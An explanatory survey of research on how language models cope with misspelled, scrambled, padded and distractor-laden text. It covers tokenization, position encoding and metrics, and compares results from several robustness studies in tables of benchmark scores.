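# How language models read corrupted, noisy and competing text, and what this shows about their use of context

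## What is tested when a model is given damaged text?

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next unit of text is, based on the text supplied to it, called the context. It writes by choosing one unit, adding it to the context and computing again. To study damaged text, researchers start with a passage or a question whose answer they know. They make a controlled change, called a perturbation, by misspelling the text, rearranging it or surrounding it with other material, and compare the model's output before and after.

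Researchers test models on damaged text partly for a practical reason, which is that people mistype and software that turns scanned pages into text misreads letters. The results also bear on how the models work. When a model still answers correctly despite the damage, something in the input or in the model must have supplied the answer, and it is often hard to tell what.

### Tokens

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Each token has a number that identifies a row in a table of learned vectors. This row is the token's embedding, and the model receives the embeddings rather than the letters.

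Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) explain in *TokSuite* that most tokenizers behave like compressors: they give a common word its own token and split a rare one into pieces. A misspelled word is nearly always rare, so it usually gets split. The tokenizers of GPT-4o and Llama-3.2 both have a single token for "doctor". If the last two letters are swapped to make "doctro", GPT-4o's tokenizer produces "doct" and "ro", while Llama's produces "do", "ct" and "ro". In both cases, the "doctor" token is replaced by pieces that have little to do with medicine on their own. ByT5 treats every byte as a token, so the swap only changes the order of the last two tokens. A typo can also be common enough to get its own token, as "teh" may well be in a tokenizer built from web text full of it.

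The number of extra tokens is usually small. In the test prompts of *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), each with one wrong or transposed letter in one word, the token count grew by about 8% on average. What matters more is that a typo changes the letters and the segmentation at once. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) keeps the two apart by comparing typos with retokenization, which cuts the same visible text in different places. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, fed clean arithmetic problems to the model Qwen3-30B one character per token, and its accuracy fell only from 94.1% to 91.4%. Fragmentation alone did little harm there. Nor does harm require fragmentation. When Altıntaş and colleagues changed "week" to "weak" in "The number of days in a week is", 6 of their 14 models went wrong,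 although both words exist as whole tokens. (These are small models, of about a billion parameters, and identical except for their tokenizers.)

### Layers, attention and position

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the computation as a running sum. Each token starts as a vector, called its embedding, and each layer adds to it. The vector at a given layer is the token's hidden state. After the last layer, the model turns the latest token's hidden state into a score for every entry in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities.

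Each layer makes two additions to a token's hidden state. One comes from attention, in which several units called heads compare the current token with earlier ones and add a mixture of their hidden states, weighted by that comparison. The other comes from a feed-forward network, which works on one position at a time (*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, 2025). A damaged word can therefore get help from its neighbours only through attention, and only from those to its left. In "The doctro moved", the hidden states for the pieces of "doctro" can draw on "The" but not on "moved". The model can combine "doctro" and "moved" only at "moved" and later positions.

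Attention by itself compares contents and ignores places. Li (2026), in *Position Encoding in Transformers*, states this as an equation: if $P$ is any reordering of the tokens $X$, then $\mathrm{Attn}(PX) = P\,\mathrm{Attn}(X)$. Shuffle the input and the outputs come back shuffled in the same way, otherwise unchanged. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would yield the same three vectors. (The equation assumes that every token can attend to every other. A model that looks only to the left gets some information about order from that restriction.)

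Designers therefore add position encoding. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each absolute position, BLOOM subtracts a penalty that grows with distance, and the Llama, Qwen and Mistral models use rotary encoding. In rotary encoding, an attention head computes a "query" vector $q$ for the token doing the comparing and a "key" vector $k$ for each token it compares with, then rotates each vector by an angle proportional to its position. With positions $m$ and $n$ and rotation rate $\theta$, the match between them becomes

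$$q_m^{\top} R((n-m)\theta)\, k_n ,$$

where $R$ is the rotation. Only the distance $n-m$ remains. The difference matters for damaged text. One extra token near the start pushes every later token along by one place. In GPT-2 each of those tokens then gets a different position vector, while in a rotary model the distances among them stay as they were.

### Four kinds of test

An experiment might give a model the sentence "The doctor moved to Paris in May" and the question "Where did the doctor move?" The experiments fall into four kinds, according to what they do to such a sentence.

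| Kind of test | Condition | Text given to the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | Clean | The doctor moved to Paris in May. |
| Damaged words | Typos | The doctro movd to Parris in Mqy. |
| Damaged words | Scrambling | hTe rotcdo vedom to siPra in aMy. |
| Disturbed layout or order | Jitter | tHe doctor to moved PARIS in May. |
| Disturbed layout or order | Full reordering | Paris May the in moved doctor to. |
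| Added text to ignore | Distractor | The doctor moved to Paris in May. The nurse moved to Lisbon in June. |
| Added text to ignore | Interleaving | The My doctor neighbour moved painted to his Paris kitchen in last May week. |
| Conflicting instructions | Two directions | Reply with the city only. The doctor moved to Paris in May. Reply with the month only. |

The typo row contains one example of each of the four edits long used in spelling-correction research. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) lists them as insertion, deletion, substitution and transposition. Studies apply these edits in very different amounts. Zhuo and colleagues choose a share of the words and apply all four edits, one after another, to each chosen word. *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets a rate per character. If each character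 has a 30% chance of replacement, about 83% of five-letter words will contain at least one error, so a 30% rate per character can damage far more words than a 30% rate per word.

Scrambling makes text look worse to a person but keeps every letter. Zhuo and colleagues also insert invisible characters between the visible ones. A human reader sees no change, but the tokenizer splits "the" into three separate letters, each followed by a noise token.

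"Jitter" has no settled definition in this literature. *NL-Augmenter* (2021) includes a "whitespace perturbation" that adds or removes spaces at random. *NLPerturbator* (2024) distinguishes extra spaces between words from extra spaces inside them, and *Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations* (2021) treats random capitals and shuffled words as separate methods. Here jitter means small random irregularities in spacing, line breaks, letter case or word position that leave the words intact. A space in the middle of "moved" damages the word, so it does not count as jitter.

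Even a change that leaves every word intact can alter the model's input. Tran (2026) catalogues 68 perturbations in 11 families in *perturber*, and notes that adding spaces or quotation marks at the edge of a text shifts the position of every token after them. Tran calls this padding the most disruptive family in practice, but gives no accuracy figures. If the claim holds for models with rotary position embeddings, the shift can hardly be the whole reason, because the distances between tokens within the text stay the same.

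Distractors and interleaving both keep all the original words in order. The difficulty is in selecting the relevant text, which is harder when the added text resembles the information needed to answer the question, as the nurse's move to Lisbon does. Psychologists and machine-learning researchers call the loss of accuracy interference.

Conflicting instructions are a different sort of test from the other conditions, in which "Paris" is always a correct answer. When one line asks for the city only and another for the month only, no answer satisfies both, so an experimenter must decide which instruction the model should follow before scoring the result. Tran's catalogue similarly excludes hidden added instructions from robustness testing because they change the task.

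It is also worth checking whether the original answer remains correct in the other conditions. Tran used a second language model to judge whether each perturbed text kept its meaning. The model rated the meaning as unchanged for every layout change, but for only 74% of the word-level edits, which include typos, synonyms and dropped short words. Some "errors" on damaged text may therefore be reasonable answers to a question that the damage altered.

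### Three sources of a correct answer

Suppose the model receives "The doctor moved to Prais in May" and replies "Paris". It could have worked out the answer from the damaged word, since all five letters are there and few place names fit them. It could also have used the surrounding text. If the next sentence mentions the doctor's new flat beside the Eiffel Tower, a model could answer correctly even with the city's name blacked out. Prior knowledge of the passage is no help here, because the sentence is invented. But a model completing "The capital of Frnace is" could rely mostly on prior knowledge.

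Many tests don't separate the three sources a model could use: the letters of the damaged words, the undamaged text around them, and memory of the original from training. One of the scrambled problems in Zhuo and colleagues' paper begins "A bero tskea 2 tsolb of uelb frebi", for "A robe takes 2 bolts of blue fiber". Each scrambled word keeps all its letters, and the numeral and shortest words are unchanged because the procedure alters only words of three letters or more. A model may also have seen the problem in training, since it comes from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems public since 2021. Zhuo and colleagues suggest that when only part of a text contains typos, models may recover some of the meaning from the undamaged words, but they did not isolate this effect.

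In multiple-choice tests, clean answer options can help a model make up for damage to the question. In the examples Tran reports from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, only the question is perturbed and the options stay clean, so a model that can make out half the question may still find the one option that fits. Altıntaş and colleagues chose forty general-knowledge questions that almost all their models answer correctly when the text is clean. This is sensible for measuring how often damage causes errors, but less informative about why models still answer some questions correctly, since a few legible words may be enough to recall a familiar fact.

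A model can also combine the sources, using the letters to narrow the candidates and the context to choose one. A correct answer does not identify its source, because each route produces the same word. To separate the sources, an experimenter has to remove one, for instance by using invented facts that no model could have memorised or by presenting damaged words in isolation. Wrong answers are also ambiguous, because a model can fail to use information that is available. Six models missed the "weak" question even though the rest of the sentence and common knowledge both pointed to seven.

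### Accuracy and likelihood

Accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly. Because models differ in accuracy on clean text, Altıntaş and colleagues report the relative drop, which is the accuracy lost divided by the accuracy on clean text. The average drop they found for English text with typos, scanning errors and similar noise is 0.15, equivalent to a fall from 80% to 68%.

A flip is a change from a correct answer to an incorrect one, or the reverse. Flips in opposite directions cancel out, so average accuracy can stay about the same even when many answers change. Tran found that swapping in easily confused words left net accuracy almost unchanged on every model tested, yet around fifty answers changed on each.

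Negative log-likelihood, or NLL, requires no question at all. It measures how improbable a model finds a text of $T$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$:

$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

The score is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave each token, given the tokens before it. A higher score means the model gave the text lower probabilities. On clean Wikipedia text, Chan and colleagues measured a mean of 3.92 for GPT-2, a small model from 2019. If these are natural logarithms, that corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 50 per token. At a typo rate of 5%, the mean was 5.91, or about 1 in 370.

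If the damaged tokens are among those scored, NLL rises simply because typos are improbable, even in a model that recovers every word, so the rise does not in itself show a loss of comprehension. More damage does not always raise NLL, either. In the same experiment, NLL was 7.19 at a typo rate of 30% and 6.96 at 50%, although GPT-2's continuations at 50% were less like the ones it wrote after clean text. Chan and colleagues do not explain the reversal. One possible explanation is that NLL is averaged over tokens. Heavy damage breaks words into more and shorter tokens, and each of these may be easier to predict.

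### Behaviour and mechanism

Accuracy and NLL describe behaviour, meaning how a model's output depends on its input. A mechanism is the steps inside the model that produce this dependence. Zhuo and colleagues report a behavioural result, that DeepSeek-Reasoner solved 90.4% of the GSM8K problems with every eligible word scrambled. They attribute such tolerance to a mechanism in which rotary encoding keeps neighbouring letters close enough for attention to treat them as a set, but they acknowledge that they have not traced the robustness to particular components or design choices. A direct test would compare models that differ only in their position encoding, much as Altıntaş and colleagues compared models that differ only in their tokenizers.

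Chan and colleagues caution that two perturbations may change the output by similar amounts while disrupting different parts of the computation, and that the output may change little even when the hidden states change a lot. Researchers therefore also intervene inside the model. In activation patching, for example, they copy internal values from a run on clean text into a run on damaged text to see whether the output recovers. Chan and colleagues treat recovery as evidence that the patched component is associated with the behaviour under those conditions, not as proof of how the model reads.

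## How much spelling damage can models read through?

Some models can solve arithmetic problems in which nearly every word is scrambled, but fail most of the same problems when each word contains several typos. Zhuo and colleagues found this on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, by damaging the text of each problem in three ways. They left the instruction before each problem intact.

### Typos, scrambled words and invisible characters

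The typo method applies a deletion, a replacement, a swap and an insertion, in that order, to every word it selects. "World" could become "wold", then "w0ld", then "w0dl" and finally "w0adl", which has three of the five original letters and two wrong characters. People seldom make four mistakes in one short word, so the method is far harsher than ordinary mistyping.

Scrambling destroys less information, because few longer words have anagrams. Zhuo and colleagues applied typos and scrambling to 30%, 50%, 70% or 100% of the words that had at least three letters and no other characters. Numerals therefore stayed intact, but number words such as "three" could be altered.

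The third method inserts one, two or three invisible characters after every original character, including digits and spaces. The invisible characters are Unicode variation selectors, codes that normally specify which version of a symbol to draw.

The table gives the percentage of problems solved by a selection of the models. In "Thinking" mode, Qwen3 writes a long chain of thought before its answer. DeepSeek-Reasoner and DeepSeek-Chat are the thinking and ordinary modes of DeepSeek-V3.1.

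| Model | Clean | Typos, 30% of words | Typos, 100% | Scrambled, 30% | Scrambled, 100% | 1 invisible character | 3 invisible characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4 | 74.8 | 16.0 | 91.9 | 90.4 | 88.5 | 70.6 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 96.3 | 69.0 | 11.9 | 87.5 | 82.6 | 82.2 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 96.4 | 68.4 | 6.6 | 91.8 | 58.0 | 79.8 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 94.8 | 50.3 | 3.3 | 85.7 | 71.6 | 66.3 | 19.9 |
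| Qwen3-32B | 95.8 | 62.0 | 5.5 | 83.0 | 62.2 | 53.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 95.6 | 61.6 | 2.7 | 81.5 | 38.4 | 57.5 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 94.1 | 48.2 | 1.1 | 71.6 | 40.7 | 43.4 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.2 | 45.9 | 2.0 | 67.0 | 14.0 | 18.8 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 59.0 | 17.2 | 0.6 | 26.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.6 | 62.5 | 6.9 | 79.8 | 35.8 | 10.0 | 1.1 |

(The main text of the paper gives 57.5% as the score of Qwen3-30B with three invisible characters. The appendix shows that this is its score with one, in thinking mode.)

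DeepSeek-Reasoner lost only 4 points when every eligible word was scrambled, but 78 points when every eligible word had typos. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the difference to typos destroying some of a word's letters, while scrambling only reorders them. The number of edits also matters. When they applied each of the four edits alone, none lowered accuracy by more than 40%, even with every eligible word affected. Deletion did the most harm and insertion the least, which fits their explanation because insertion keeps all the original letters.

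Inserting invisible characters also leaves every letter in place, yet only DeepSeek-Reasoner still solved most problems when three of them followed each visible character. Much of the difficulty comes from their variety. Qwen3-30B solved 67.1% of the problems when the experimenters inserted the same invisible character every time, and 2.2% when they drew from all 256 variation selectors.

Llama-3.1-70B scored only 10.0% at one invisible character, while the smaller Qwen3-30B scored 43.4%. Zhuo and colleagues describe the Llama family as less robust in general, but their typo results don't support this. With typos in 30% of words, Llama-3.1-70B solved 62.5% of the problems, more than any Qwen3 model outside thinking mode. A single worked example of cleaning up text with invisible characters also partly fixed its weakness there, raising its score from 10.0% to 50.8%. The comparison between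 families is slightly uneven because the Llama models received English instructions and the others Chinese ones.

Thinking mode usually helped. When 30% of words had typos, it raised Qwen3-235B's score by 18 points and Qwen3-30B's by 13. But when every word was scrambled, it lowered Qwen3-235B's score by nearly 14 points, and the paper doesn't explain why.

### Typos that resemble human typing

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, tried to make typos more realistic with MulTypo, a program that imitates the mistakes people make on a physical keyboard. It picks words with a probability proportional to the square root of their length, because people make more errors in longer words, and makes one edit at a time. It never changes a word's first letter and favours positions towards the end. When it replaces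 a letter, it uses the key immediately to the left or right, and it swaps two letters only if different hands type them. Insertions make up about 15% of the edits, and deletions, replacements and swaps about 28% each. The program skips digits and number words so that models don't get answers wrong just because a quantity changed.

The researchers used rates of 10%, 40% and 70%, where 10% means one edit for every ten words. These percentages are not comparable with those of Zhuo and colleagues. The mildest typo condition in the GSM8K experiment has four edits in each of 30% of the eligible words, or twelve edits per ten eligible words, while the harshest condition here has seven edits per ten words.

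To check that MulTypo's typos looked realistic, Zhao and colleagues asked at least 15 people per language to judge damaged sentences. On average, English readers called 10 of 15 MulTypo sentences natural, compared with 4.8 of 15 from a program that ignores keyboard layout. People judged the sentences less favourably as the typo rate rose.

They then tested 18 open models of roughly 1 to 13 billion parameters, in up to 12 languages. Results differed sharply between two of the tasks, XNLI and MGSM. In XNLI, a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. MGSM consists of GSM8K problems in several languages. The Qwen models' accuracy on XNLI hardly changed at a 10% typo rate. Their accuracy on MGSM fell from about 40% on clean text to about 27% at a 70% typo rate, and that of the Gemma models fell from about 48% to 33% at a 40% rate.

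Zhao and colleagues conclude that damaged tokens disrupt multi-step reasoning more than classification. This is plausible because a model may need every sentence of an arithmetic problem, so one misread word can lead to a wrong answer. To detect a contradiction, it may need only a single clear clash between two sentences. Results on 60 harder problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest, also fit this conclusion, since accuracy generally fell as the typo rate rose.

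But the measurements may exaggerate the difference. The experimenters limited each MGSM answer to 200 tokens, and a model that uses some of them to sort out a damaged problem can reach the limit before it gives the result. The limit may have cut off many answers even to clean problems. In the experiment by Zhuo and colleagues, the Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters solved about 90% of clean English GSM8K problems, far above the 40% average here, although this average includes other languages and a smaller model, which must account for part of the gap.

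A model can get about a third of the XNLI questions right by guessing, but almost none of the arithmetic problems, so its XNLI score also has less room to fall. Zhao and colleagues found this effect in one small model, Gemma-3-4B, which they tested in English, German, French and Hindi with typos from three sources.

| Source of typos | MGSM, 10% | MGSM, 40% | MGSM, 70% | XNLI, 10% | XNLI, 40% | XNLI, 70% |
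|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edits | 46.9 | 26.0 | 12.0 | 56.3 | 48.8 | 40.7 |
| Wikipedia typos | 53.3 | 36.2 | 16.4 | 57.7 | 50.2 | 38.8 |
| MulTypo | 53.8 | 42.7 | 38.8 | 55.8 | 49.3 | 43.2 |

When the MulTypo rate rose from 10% to 70%, the model's accuracy fell by 15 points on MGSM and by under 13 on XNLI. But guessing alone gets a third of XNLI answers right. Measured above that level, XNLI accuracy fell from 22.5 to 9.9 points, a loss of more than half, while MGSM accuracy fell by only 28%. With random edits, the corresponding losses were about 68% and 74%. For this model, then, inference between sentences looks robust mainly because guessing keeps the score high.

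### Natural typos and natural rates

The Wikipedia typos in the table come from Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025), in *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*. They searched Wikipedia's edit history for words that editors had changed by one character, assumed that each change corrected a typo, and collected 9,370 pairs of words in English.

In Zhao and colleagues' MGSM results, MulTypo did the least harm at every rate, and at 70% the Wikipedia typos were nearly as damaging as random edits. This conflicts with their own ranking, which places MulTypo between the other two. The Wikipedia typos may do more harm than MulTypo partly because they include some changes from one real word to another, which alter the meaning and leave no visible misspelling. They may also include errors in number words, which MulTypo leaves unchanged. Whatever the reason, tests with generated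 typos can underestimate the damage that genuine errors do, even when the generated typos look natural to people.

A test can also use real typos but insert them at an unrealistic rate. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues chose how many words to replace, with a default of 20% of a sentence and at most four words, and this put typos in 9% to 15% of the words in XNLI. A history of corrections shows which mistakes people make, but not how many remain in a typical message to a chatbot, and neither research group measured that. The naturalness judgments suggest that text with typo rates of 40% or 70% is uncommon, so scores at those rates are better treated as stress tests than as predictions of everyday performance.

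Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues tested now-outdated models, including mBERT, BLOOM and Falcon, after training them further on each task. Accuracy on XNLI, which tests inference between sentences, fell by 4.4 to 6.5 points. When the task was to classify what a user wants from a short request, the average loss was under one point. Inference tolerated misspellings better than arithmetic did, but here it was much more fragile than the task it was compared with. The researchers attribute this to length, since an XNLI example contained about three times as many misspelled words as an example from the other tasks.

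Results for different languages are also hard to compare. At a 10% rate, Zhao and colleagues found that the Gemma models lost 11.9% of their average score in Russian and 1.5% in German, and gained 2.0% in English. The Qwen models lost 17.5% in Bengali and 5.6% in English. By contrast, Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues found the largest losses in English. On XNLI, mBERT lost 10.6 points in English and 3.0 in Hindi, but 14% of the English words had typos, compared with 9% of the Hindi words.

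### Larger and smaller models

In the experiment by Zhuo and colleagues, larger models did much better on heavily damaged text. With every eligible word scrambled, accuracy rose from 0.8% for Qwen3-0.6B to 14.0% for Qwen3-8B, 62.2% for Qwen3-32B and 71.6% for Qwen3-235B. Their claim that larger models were consistently more robust is too strong, however, because Qwen3-32B beat Qwen3-235B by almost 12 points with typos in 30% of words. Qwen3-32B also beat the nearly equal-sized Qwen3-30B in almost every damaged condition, perhaps because Qwen3-30B uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token.

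The advantage shrinks at lower typo rates. Zhao and colleagues found that at a 10% rate, the smallest Gemma model lost 9.9% of its clean score and the largest lost 3.7%. In the OLMo family, the smallest lost 9.5% and the largest 4.3%. The smallest and largest Qwen models both lost 5.7%, and the middle one lost 8.2%. Neither instruction tuning, which is further training to follow requests, nor extra worked examples in the prompt made the models more tolerant of typos.

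*LANTERN* (2026) reports no clear relation between model size and tolerance of noise. On MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles in story form, Phi-4 lost 9.79% under one kind of character noise, while the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B gained slightly. Such gains can mislead, because a small model that is mostly guessing on clean puzzles has little accuracy to lose, and its score will vary by chance. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) addresses this problem by focusing on the 28 of its 41 models that scored above 30% on clean requests. Even among these, a high clean score did not predict tolerance of typos. Qwen2-7B had the best clean accuracy, at 71.8%, but lost nearly nine times as much under typos as Qwen2.5-7B, a later model of the same size. The difference must come from something in the training, but the experiment cannot identify the cause.

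### Newer models

Two experiments from 2026 include recent commercial models, and they give very different impressions. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, used MulTypo at the same three rates. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, GPT-5.2 fell from 85.7% on clean text to 84.9% at a 10% typo rate and 80.8% at 70%. DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 83.6% to 77.3% at 70%. Grammatical errors lowered scores more than typos did. When the researchers rewrote the questions in simulated beginner's English without typos, GPT-5.2 scored between 68.8% and 73.7%, depending on the imagined writer's first language.

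In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed a single character in 10% of the words and found larger losses in GPT-5.4. They either replaced a letter with a neighbour on the keyboard or swapped two adjacent characters, and they tested the model with extended reasoning off and with it set to high. Each score in the table is the percentage of 100 questions the model answered correctly. In BoolQ the model answers yes-or-no questions about a passage, in PIQA it chooses between two ways to achieve a practical goal, and in HellaSwag it picks the most sensible continuation of a text.

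| Benchmark | Reasoning off: clean | Keyboard errors | Swaps | Reasoning high: clean | Keyboard errors | Swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 88 | 77 | 87 | 89 | 70 | 86 |
| PIQA | 95 | 79 | 88 | 91 | 83 | 90 |
| HellaSwag | 83 | 77 | 86 | 86 | 63 | 78 |
| GSM8K | 97 | 93 | 82 | 96 | 87 | 73 |

On GSM8K, swaps in 10% of the words lowered GPT-5.4's score by 15 points with reasoning off. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, a 70% typo rate lowered the strongest models' scores on the same benchmark by only 5 to 7 points. Much of this difference is probably due to how numbers were treated. MulTypo does not alter them, whereas Zhu and colleagues allowed edits to numerals. A swap that turns 48 into 84 produces another ordinary number, and a model that correctly solves the altered problem is marked wrong. Among GSM8K problems that four smaller open models had solved on clean text, 77% of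 the answers became wrong when a swap hit a numeral, compared with 33% when it did not. Because 33% is still a large share, misread words also played a part.

Numerals cannot explain why the two studies' results on HellaSwag differ so much. Zhu and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from 2026, fell from 86.3% to 69.3% with keyboard errors in 10% of words and to 36.0% at 30%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Liu and colleagues found losses of only about 3 points on the same benchmark at a 70% rate, even in models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. The two studies may have edited different parts of the prompt. Liu and colleagues altered the questions, while Zhu and colleagues describe their edits as changes to the prompt, and errors in the answer options would make the choice much harder.

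Zhu and colleagues showed that the location of the damage matters. They added an irrelevant sentence to arithmetic problems and put swaps either in that sentence or in an equally long stretch of text needed for the solution. Accuracy fell by 21.0 points when the swaps were in the needed text and by 2.5 points when they were in the irrelevant sentence. The type of error matters too. Llama-3.3-70B solved 95% of 100 clean GSM8K problems. It solved 79% when a tenth of the words contained swaps, but 93% when a fifth of the words contained the kind of letter confusions that scanning software makes.

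Keyboard errors lowered GPT-5.4's average score on the four benchmarks by 14.7 points with reasoning set to high and by 9.3 with reasoning off. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning amplifies the damage. Each benchmark had 100 questions, so a difference such as 82% against 73% on GSM8K could be chance, though the average difference over all 400 questions is less likely to be. The conclusion does not hold for all models, since thinking mode helped both Qwen3 models handle typos in the experiment by Zhuo and colleagues.

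Typos in instructions can do more damage than typos in a question. Liu and colleagues also used IFEval, a rule-based test of whether a model's text meets explicit requirements. At a 70% typo rate, the score of GPT-5.2 fell from 0.784 to 0.529 and that of DeepSeek-V3.2 from 0.747 to 0.555. A requirement such as a word limit may appear only once in the prompt, leaving the model nothing else to recover it from. The same typo rate lowered GPT-5.2's win rate only from 0.922 to 0.914 on AlpacaFarm, where another model judged the general quality of its replies against reference answers.

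*Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) tested Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B on Korean exam questions. Korean writing groups its letters, called jamo, into syllable blocks. Errors in single letters lowered both models' accuracy more than missing spaces did. None of these experiments tested the newest flagship models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon.

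## Do models recover damaged words from their letters or from the context?

An experimenter can test what a model gets from the letters of a damaged word by showing it "Prais" on its own and asking for the original. To test what it gets from the context, the experimenter can blank out the word in "The doctor moved to Prais in May" and ask what belongs in the gap. Varying both the damage to the word and the amount of surrounding sentence removed would show whether the model relies more on context as the letters get worse.

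### The damaged word on its own

In *Close or Cloze?* (COLING 2025), Luke Moffett and Bhuwan Dhingra tested how well models recover damaged words from their letters. (A cloze test asks the reader to fill a gap using the surrounding words.) They gave models a damaged word and asked for the original. They damaged the words using nine methods from earlier research, which they grouped into phonetic changes, typos and visual changes such as replacing a letter with a similar-looking symbol. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-2 recovered the words at least as well as people did. The open models Llama-2, Mistral and Falcon did worse than people, especially on visual changes.

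Strong models can therefore often recover a damaged word from its letters alone, though they may also use the surrounding sentence when they have one. Moffett and Dhingra found that the open models' scores without context correlated with their scores in context. The models could be using the same ability in both cases, but a generally better model would probably do better on both tests anyway.

### How often do scrambled letters leave a choice?

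The letters of a scrambled word can identify it only if no other word has the same letters. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, counted how often this condition fails in English. ("Typoglycemia" is a joking name for the ability to read words with jumbled inner letters.) They alphabetized the inner letters of every distinct word in the British National Corpus, a collection of about 100 million words of British speech and writing. This turns both "form" and "from" into "form", and both "except" and "expect" into "ecepxt". Only 1,372 of the 1,094,782 distinct words, about one in 800, ended up with the same spelling as another. Sorting the first and last letters too, which makes "who" and "how" identical, raised the number to 13,904, or about one in 79.

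These proportions understate how common ambiguity is in running text, because some of the affected words are very common. Multiplying the number of affected words by their average frequency gives about 2.5 million occurrences when only the inner letters are sorted, and nearly 36 million, roughly a third of the corpus, when all the letters are sorted. Many of these cases are still easy to resolve. For example, "with" has the same letters as "whit", but a reader who always guessed "with" would almost never be wrong.

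To test whether context could settle the ambiguous cases, Sperduti and Moreo used BERT, a 2018 model trained to fill gaps using the words on both sides. They replaced each ambiguous word with a gap and compared the scores BERT gave to the candidates. The right word scored highest in 96.6% of cases when the candidates shared their first and last letters, and in 97.0% when they only had to have the same set of letters.

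Common words dominate these averages. BERT chose "cloud" over "could" 99.9% of the time when "cloud" was correct, so it was not simply picking the more common word. But it chose "spectre" over "sceptre" only 39% of the time when "spectre" was correct. BERT's task was also easier than reading scrambled text, because the researchers supplied the candidate words and left the rest of the sentence clean. In a fully scrambled passage, a model has to recover the context as well.

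Sperduti and Moreo then trained three small BERT models from scratch on Wikipedia. One was trained on clean text, one on text with the inner letters of words sorted, and one on text with all letters of words sorted, with words of fewer than four letters left unchanged. They compared the models on GLUE, a collection of tests of language understanding. After 500,000 training steps, the average scores were 0.712 for the clean model, 0.675 for the inner-sorted model and 0.694 for the fully sorted model. Scores dropped most on CoLA, which tests whether a model can identify grammatical sentences. The clean model scored 0.195, the inner-sorted model 0.106 and the fully sorted model 0.072.

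With four times as much training, the model with sorted inner letters reached 0.709, while the fully sorted model stayed at 0.694. Sperduti and Moreo conclude that sorting the inner letters mostly disguises the information in a text, while sorting all the letters destroys some of it. Their count of ambiguous words fits this, but lost information cannot explain why the fully sorted model was ahead after 500,000 steps. They also did not give the clean model the extra training, so the near-tie at the end is between a model with sorted inner letters trained for two million steps and a clean model trained for half a million.

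The models trained on sorted text did not have to recover damaged words. Sorting always turns "people" into "pelope", and the tokenizer built for that text has a single token for "pelope", so for the model this is the word's normal spelling. Sperduti and Moreo acknowledge that the result has nothing to do with a human-like tolerance of reordered letters. It shows that English text loses little of what these tests require when the order of the inner letters is removed, but not whether a model trained on ordinary spelling can get from "pelope" to "people".

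### Varying the letters and the context together

In *Word Form Matters*, Wei, Gao and colleagues (2025) varied both the letters and the context given to models trained on ordinary text. They took passages from SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, and picked target words of at least ten letters that the tokenizer normally keeps whole. In each target they shuffled a run of neighbouring letters covering 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the inner letters. At 50%, "relationship" became "relatinioshp". They also kept one of the same five percentages of the other words in the sentence and replaced the rest with underscores. They ran all 25 combinations on 7,556 samples with Llama models of 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters.

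They did not ask the models to name the word. Instead, they measured how closely the model's internal representation of the scrambled word resembled that of the original:

$$\mathrm{SemRecScore}^{(L)} = \frac{x_o^{(L)} \cdot x_s^{(L)}}{\lVert x_o^{(L)} \rVert \, \lVert x_s^{(L)} \rVert}$$

Here $x_o^{(L)}$ is the hidden state of the original word at layer $L$, and $x_s^{(L)}$ is the hidden state of the last piece of the scrambled word. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The last piece is the sensible choice because the hidden states of earlier pieces can't contain information from the whole word.

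The scrambled word's vector did not resemble the original's before the first layer, but it grew more similar from layer to layer. By the last layer, the similarity score was close to 1 when a quarter of the inner letters were shuffled, but only about 0.5 when all of them were. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores for heavily scrambled words fell again in the later layers, which the researchers take as a sign that large models reinterpret such words as something unrelated.

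At a given level of scrambling, removing context made almost no difference, apart from a slight drop when no other words remained. This was true even for the 3-billion-parameter model when all the inner letters were shuffled, where one would most expect context to help. Wei and colleagues conclude that models recover words mainly from word form, meaning the letters, and that context contributes very little.

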